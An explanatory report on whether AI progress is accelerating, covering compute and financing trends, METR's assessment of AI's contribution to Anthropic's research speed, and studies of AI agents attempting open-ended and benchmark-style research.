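The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. That adds up to roughly a 10,000-fold increase. But the yearly rate is an average over about six years and could hide a recent slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues note that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024.

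The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's release had set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but these weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, appear in the company's accounts.

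Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if training runs last longer. Runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that labs will probably reach this limit around 2027. If everything else stayed the same, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

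Labs can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Acquiring the rest would give them three to five times as much, but after that their compute could grow no faster than the world's.

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that compute growth would soon slow. Bigger projects take longer to build, and investors spending hundreds of billions of dollars would want to see the returns on one expansion before they paid for the next. There is little sign of a slowdown at the largest sites yet. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the current record holder has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. But a data centre that opens now mostly reflects decisions made about two years ago,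 so a loss of confidence among investors in 2026 would barely show up in these figures.

### Money and memory chips

Spending plans respond sooner. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, at nearly $700 billion. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone were planning to spend up to about $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). Some of this money goes on maintenance, leases and power contracts instead of new chips, but companies that had lost faith in more compute would be unlikely to raise their spending plans.

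The four companies may find it harder to keep raising their capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by the four and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that Alphabet and Meta already have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their operations bring in. Profitable companies can borrow to cover the difference for years, but they then depend on lenders continuing to believe in AI.

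So far, lenders are financing the growth in AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the expansion. About $15 billion pays for data centres, and the other $34.5 billion buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years.

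Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This seems right for now, but the terms of the loan for the chips show how much the lenders rely on Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that part but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion of debt, which has no such protection and is repaid last. If suppliers stopped giving these guarantees, labs could find it much harder to borrow for compute long before their models stopped improving.

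More spending can't immediately increase the supply of chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that AI data centres now take about half of the available memory-chip capacity through supply agreements and locked-in orders, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 (Android Authority, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, 2026). AI companies are outbidding phone makers for memory, and labs that want more have to pay higher prices or wait for new factories.

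### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They noted that OpenAI's research compute, for both training and experiments, had grown at nearly the same rate.

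In their model, compute lengthens the time horizon in two ways. Larger training runs produce better models directly, and more experiments lead to better algorithms, which make each training run more effective. With the figures they use for OpenAI, the relationship is roughly:

growth in time horizon = 0.45 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experiment compute)

If the logarithmic growth rates of both kinds of compute halve, so does the time horizon's growth rate. In the model, AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, because it has no separate term for research labour. The forecast therefore assumes the bottleneck argument is correct and can't be evidence for it. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45%, instead of 50%.

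The 0.45 estimate comes from comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The time horizon rose at a fairly steady rate over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the gains shrank somewhat among the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

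They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% rate seven years later than the trend implied. The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI reaches more of the easier ones before the slowdown. If returns to training compute also fall, as they may have for the largest models in the two families, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

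Progress has since been faster than these dates implied. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time at about three months since 2024, and extrapolate to tasks of several months by mid-2028. The faster trend also casts doubt on the formula. Doubling every three months means 16-fold growth a year, so if the time horizon had grown in proportion to compute, OpenAI's research compute would also have grown about 16-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that total spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Better chips mean each dollar buys about 50% more compute each year, but that still leaves growth far below 16-fold. Better training methods probably explain some of the difference, and AI's own contribution to research may too. A slowdown in compute growth would still matter, but progress might not slow in proportion.

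### Less progress per chip, or fewer chips

A flattening curve of AI progress could mean that each unit of compute buys less progress, or that labs are buying fewer units than the old trend would require. Public data would look different in the two cases:

| Evidence | Less progress per unit of compute | Fewer units bought |
|---|---|---|
| Spending plans and chip sales | Keep growing, at least at first | Grow more slowly or fall |
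| Largest training runs | Keep growing | Grow more slowly |
| Benchmark gain from ten times the compute | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Large models compared with small ones of the same design | Smaller advantage | Same advantage, but fewer large models |

Diminishing returns can also limit computing power. If larger models disappoint, investors will eventually pay for fewer chips, and someone who looks only at the later sales figures will miss the original cause.

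Comparisons within a model family can mislead. Performance appeared to tail off among the largest models that Whitfill and colleagues tested, partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, which left the largest model with too little data to make full use of its compute. After the researchers corrected for this, the points lay closer to a straight line. A lab that looked only at the raw scores might have concluded that scaling had stopped helping, when its mistake was to use too much of the compute on model size and too little on data.

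There is little public evidence that progress at the frontier per unit of compute is falling. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Chip sales grew more slowly over this period than in 2023. But reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which figures for training compute leave out, so some of the apparent improvement in the return on training comes from using more compute to run the models.

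Chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, so labs and cloud companies may be buying fewer chips than the old trend would require. The evidence suggests that supply is the limit. Memory is scarce, and Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If buyers had lost interest, chips and memory would be getting cheaper and data centres would have spare capacity. A shortage can still cause a cost-driven slowdown, because chips in a training run can't serve paying customers. The more those customers are willing to pay, the more improvement a lab needs from the run to justify it.

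## METR's examination of Anthropic's research

Outsiders measuring returns to AI research have to guess at facts that labs keep private, such as how much effort the research takes and how good the unreleased models are. In 2026 Anthropic shared much of this information with METR. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. It is harder to tell whether returns are falling, because that depends on how much extra research effort the faster progress took, and estimates of AI's boost to each researcher's output range from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold.

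### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how its pretraining and reinforcement learning had improved. According to METR, they also received staff surveys and figures on training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics agreed beforehand, but could not ask about the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

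Two Anthropic researchers often met with METR, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring AI's effect on the company's research. Their help probably kept METR from misreading the data, but it also means METR did not work entirely from raw records.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the findings did depend on the removed material.

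Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. That is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies every redaction.

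### A doubling in the rate of progress

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together from the pattern of scores. This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method, describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The overlap with public benchmarks is small, so scores on the two indexes aren't interchangeable.

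Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. With the break at October 2025, METR's ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic gained about as much in one year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the other evidence and is less precise. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project share this view, though some disagree.

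Few people had expected such a large speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute, so something else would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

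METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which would rule out faster compute growth as the cause. Compute was still growing, and that growth contributed to progress both before and after October 2025.

This means the company's software progress sped up by more than the headline factor of two. Suppose better software used to supply 46% of progress, which is Tadepalli's figure for time horizons, and compute supplied the other 54%. If compute's contribution stayed the same, software's contribution had to rise from 0.46 to 1.46 times the old total rate for the total to double. Software progress would then be about 3.2 times as fast. The true split at Anthropic may be different, but any split in which compute contributes gives a figure above two.

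METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers the number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2, so Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. On these figures, AI makes progress about two-thirds faster than it would otherwise be (2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67).

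Treating the doubling as the product of two factors, instead of the sum of two amounts, gives nearly the same answer, a pace of 1.15 without AI. The uncertainty in the total acceleration matters more. The pace without AI would be 1.06 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 1.4 if it is 3. All of these figures still include some AI use, because Anthropic launched its coding agent eight months before the baseline period ended.

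METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data. It found no significant bottleneck and no strong diminishing returns, and concluded that progress could well accelerate further. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR has little confidence that its latest understanding is right.

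### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

In October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a company survey in March, the median answer was four times as productive.

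If the latest figure is right, each researcher now contributes twelve times as much effort, yet AI has sped up progress by only two-thirds. Returns per unit of effort would then be about a seventh of what they were. But some of the gap would exist even if ideas had not become harder to find, and some of it probably comes from how Anthropic asked the question.

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also bad at judging their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster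 when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging how much the tools help them.

Even when workers accurately report how much AI speeds them up, the speed-up may overstate how much value AI adds. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of twelve, but without AI the researcher would probably never have built it, and it may be worth no more than an hour or two of ordinary work. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked how much more valuable their work had become, rather than how much faster they did it. The median worker reported creating 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, and METR thinks even that may be too high.

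Kwa's July note avoids the problem by starting from what researchers produced. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps only with coding, then in the simplest economic model, research output rises with the square root of code output. Eight times as much code would then mean about 2.8 times as much research.

This result barely depends on whether code can substitute for a researcher's other work. If code is a poor substitute, people write eight times as much of it only when coding is far faster, about 23 times as fast in one of Kwa's cases. They then spend much less time on code and more on everything else. If code is a very good substitute, coding needs to be only 4.2 times as fast, but researchers spend nearly all their time on it. Output rises about 2.75-fold in the first case and 3.1-fold in the second.

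The estimate is more sensitive to what the code is worth. In an earlier METR trial, programmers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for similar work, though the data were too sparse to pin this down. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and researchers' output has roughly doubled. Some of the code may also be for things of little use, like the dashboard. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

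Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which progress rises with research labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. On this formula, doubling progress without extra compute takes researchers who are 3.5 times as productive. Kwa applied it to the second quarter of 2026, and the same steps can be applied to the two quarters before:

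| Quarter | Code per person | Research output per person | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

All the figures are multiples of the level before AI, with no correction for padded code. The last figure is close to the 1.67 that follows from METR's attribution. The first supports METR's view that other causes probably contributed a lot to the acceleration of late 2025, when AI alone would have raised the pace by only about 30%. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the formula is a guess and code output has probably kept rising since the spring, but the data are independent of the AECI.

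Greenblatt is also unsure how strongly labour affects progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double progress, and takes the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require about eight times. If each estimate follows the same kind of formula, they compare like this:

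| Researcher speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if researchers are 12 times as fast | Researcher speed-up that makes progress two-thirds faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Even in the table's most cautious row, a twelvefold speed-up produces more progress than METR attributes to AI, so waiting for experiments can explain much of the gap but not all of it. Kwa's figure of 2.5 fits the top row without further explanation. Staff have most likely overestimated their productivity, perhaps severalfold.

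Falling returns may explain some of what is left. The formulas describe a single moment, but researchers use up many of the easier ideas over a year of fast progress. Their effort would have to keep rising to keep progress two-thirds faster, so their true productivity could be higher than the figure in the last column. Anthropic may be like the imaginary lab in the first section, whose progress sped up for years while its returns fell.

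This is consistent with METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight, because a shortage of experiments can weaken the effect of faster researchers for years without stopping progress. But it does mean that a doubling of progress can't be converted into an estimate of r without a good measure of research effort. METR could measure effort using headcounts and agent spending, while the public has only Slack polls and lines of code.

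### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR lists several reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. One is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. If the company's normal pace was 30% faster than METR measured for that period, the ratio of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.5.

The industry as a whole progressed quickly during the baseline period. Epoch AI finds that growth in its public index nearly doubled from April 2024, and that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% from October 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes almost all of the faster period. The objection therefore holds only if Anthropic initially gained less from the new methods than its rivals did. That is possible, but this initial lag would have to explain much of the difference to bring the ratio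 down to 1.

A more serious problem is that the AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Labs can use such tasks directly in reinforcement learning, so models may improve on them much faster than on research that nobody can grade automatically. METR therefore limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure about other tasks.

Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models complete much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence against using benchmark trends to forecast what AI can do in a lab. It is weaker evidence about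 Anthropic, which has published little comparable data, and AI could still have sped up research there while falling short of those forecasts.

METR describes AI that mainly assists people. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that none of the measured work was fully autonomous. McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. People still do the work for which benchmark scores are the least reliable guide.

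The doubling also depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz concedes that, with only the public models, one could argue that progress jumped once when Claude Mythos arrived and then continued at the old rate. A single jump can look like a faster trend for a while. If an index normally rises 10 points a year, one model that scores 9 points above the trend will make that year's rise 1.9 times the normal rate, and the following year's rise will be back to normal.

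METR needed models trained after Mythos to tell the two apart. It had three, which it calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, and including the newest models raised it to 1.9. If there had been only one jump, the later models should have lowered the estimate. Three models are a small sample, and the next few could change the slope a lot in either direction.

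Redaction differs from the other problems because it affects how far anyone should trust METR's judgement on them. METR says the public has to rely on its opinion far more than is ideal. Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. He may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. The redactions affect the 80% attribution most, because very little of the public evidence separates AI's contribution from other causes.

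Anthropic also had no obvious reason to object to the conclusion, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fast progress appeals to investors. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access to models and free usage, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. METR also contradicted Anthropic in a separate review published the same day, which found that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

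METR may also have underestimated the speed-up. Some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen again, further automation could add to it, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

### What public data show

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect public measurements to show some sign of it. They do show clear evidence of an acceleration, but most of it predates the one METR describes.

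Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight possible trend shapes to earlier data on four measures of AI capability, then checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures (Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

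The fourth measure, from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, which may explain the result, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

These results support the worry about easily checked tasks. They also illustrate that scores alone aren't enough to separate the effect of a new training method from that of the feedback loop. METR had other evidence, but most readers have to rely on its account of the result.

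Growth in time horizons has sped up too. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an early-2026 analysis, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At that rate they double every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier figure of seven months. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR still described progress as rapid on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

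These trends can neither confirm nor rule out a doubling at Anthropic. They describe public models from all the leading labs, and a trend fitted over several years would change little after one faster year at one company. The measurements are also very noisy. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, almost four doublings.

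Public research contests offer a more direct check, because everyone can see who found each improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, with most of that work going into ideas that fail.

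METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best, Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%, while people could have expected about 4% for the same money. The models were better value than people only on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for the best model, because their returns fell faster as spending rose.

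## Tests of AI agents on open-ended research

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun all have the same measurable target, training time. Much AI research has no such target, so researchers must decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an idea. If AI is good at checkable tasks but poor at this kind of work, its help could taper off as labs use up the checkable improvements, because the work AI can't do would limit overall progress. Tests from 2026 suggest that AI is worse at open-ended research than at checkable tasks, but how long that gap will last is less clear.

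### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that isn't public yet, and that paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

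The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One is about how to measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other is about how to raise an alarm when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, web access and computing power for experiments.

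On the conference's six-point scale, the graders gave the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the alarm paper a 1 (strong reject). Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, with a median of 30%.

The agents handled the engineering much better than the coauthors had predicted. They debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed human help with only one technical fault, whereas most of the coauthors had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

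The agents' problems began when early experiments failed. The alarm agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tested don't work, but called it "a huge leap" to conclude that no others could. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

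Both agents could send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions, but the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. No one tested what a human researcher could do in six days, but a lack of time doesn't explain why the agents committed so early.

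The team also gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's agent software. It made many of the same mistakes but managed its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and beginning to test its best idea at scale only after most of the money was gone.

### Choosing experiments for a fixed goal

AI does much better when someone else has already defined the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems, each with data and a score to improve. They keep these problems secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar one from outside the test. The task is to search a pool of 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text for the best 500 million to train a small model on.

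The model under test describes an experiment in words, a separate coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem.

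Efficiency here means how little computing is needed to reach a given score. If an expert needs 20 hours of chip time and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

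Both trends can hold if later experiments add little. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, and would score 105 after 80. A model that learns twice as fast would reach 100 in 20 hours and 105 in 40, so its score after 40 hours would be only 5% higher than the expert's. A lab short of chips would still benefit, because it could match the expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours and use the rest on other problems.

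Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. An AI classifier examined 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, with 72% combining published methods, 20% following an existing recipe and 8% altering a published method. The result therefore doesn't show that models can't invent. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention to be worthwhile.

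### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

The use of newer models explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, was also 84% as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a model can come close to experts at choosing experiments and still write papers that experts reject outright.

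In TasteVal, a score shows whether each change helped, but the alarm agent had to work out for itself whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the experiment was too small. Models are weak at this kind of judgement even in TasteVal. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any smaller gain, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance.

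A reliable score partly makes up for this weakness. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their scores.

Ordinary office research is also hard to score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar problems.

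| Test | What the model receives | What the model must decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | A problem, data, a score and a coding agent | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | Opus 5.5 is 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| Shadow evaluations | A research question and a budget | What evidence would answer it, and when to start again | Experts reject both papers by Opus 4.8 |
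| Epoch AI staff work | A real work assignment | Which findings matter and when the work is good enough | None of six models meets the employee standard |

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the Epoch AI tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. Mowshowitz similarly writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

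A score of 82% doesn't mean that AI saves 82% of the work. In an earlier Epoch AI essay, an employee asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about it. The article looked passable, but had so many faults that the employee would rather have rewritten it from scratch. The employee gave AI a 5% chance of doing this task well enough by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around the start of 2029.

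None of these tests required a model to choose its own research question. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers rated the papers high for correctness but low for novelty and generality. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from how the agents had designed the study. The papers may be weaker than these ratings suggest, since the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were more generous than the human experts.

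### Supervision at OpenAI

OpenAI uses agents heavily despite these weaknesses. But its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds a full workday to the total. Before June 2026, the agents together ran for less time than the researchers worked.

A more informative finding is that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents may still have saved a lot of labour, because a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of help. But researchers often couldn't hand over a day's work and come back to a finished result. OpenAI also had to leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended work probably falls into that group more often, so agents may need even more help with it.

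OpenAI describes its current system as an automated research intern. It can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. It isn't clear how much of the increase is due to agents, because the company's computing power also grew significantly. As METR warned in July, public reports of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes.

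### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

In an Interconnects essay, Lambert accepts that models already help build their successors, but argues that friction will prevent runaway improvement. AI agents are good at improving one metric at a time, while developers of a leading model have to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in the later training stages lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls the hopes for AutoML, which tried to automate the search for better model designs, and says it never changed the work of researchers like him.

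Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas, and people have to find work for them. A researcher can give tasks to three or four agents, but few researchers could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Company leaders also have to decide which projects get computing power, though Lambert considers this a minor obstacle.

Some of this friction may shrink as models improve. Suppose half of all agent tasks need ten minutes of a researcher's attention. A researcher who does nothing else for eight hours can supervise 96 tasks a day, no matter how many agents the lab buys. If a better model needs that help on only one task in twenty, the same researcher can supervise 960.

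Friction can also weaken the feedback without ending the acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the acceleration sustains itself only if the strength of the feedback exceeds one. If the strength would be 2.5 without friction, and friction halves it, it is still 1.25. For progress to become linear, as Lambert expects, the losses would have to keep growing as AI improves. Lambert thinks they will, because more advanced systems are more complex and harder to improve.

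The evidence since then is mixed. Lambert doubted that progress on narrow tasks would make models better at designing experiments, but models have improved at this very quickly on TasteVal. However, each TasteVal problem has only one score, so the results don't show whether AI can balance many goals at once. The speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show whether Lambert is right either. He expected a huge step in 2026 as AI improved the tools and routines of research, and his prediction is about what happens after those gains run out.

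### Whether the gap will last

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three worked on the shadow evaluations. When a computer can score the answer, an agent can try many variations and keep the best, and developers can use the same score for training. An agent has no such score to help it choose which hypotheses to consider or decide whether to abandon a project and start again. If they are right, rapid gains on benchmarks are weak evidence of how soon AI could direct research.

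Improving AI may not require much open-ended research, because a lab could make a great deal of progress by improving its results on measures it already has. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development works this way. Their two questions came from academic papers, which have to offer something new, while a lab can benefit from a combination of old methods like those most of the TasteVal experts used.

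The gap could also be a delay of months rather than a lasting limit. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, efficiency on the four TasteVal problems rose eightfold with the score visible and about ninefold with it hidden. Hiding the score cut efficiency roughly in half, a loss that models make up in about three months at the recent pace of improvement. This is the best evidence against a widening gap, but it comes from two models and four problems, and those problems still had a definite measure of success, even though the models couldn't see it.

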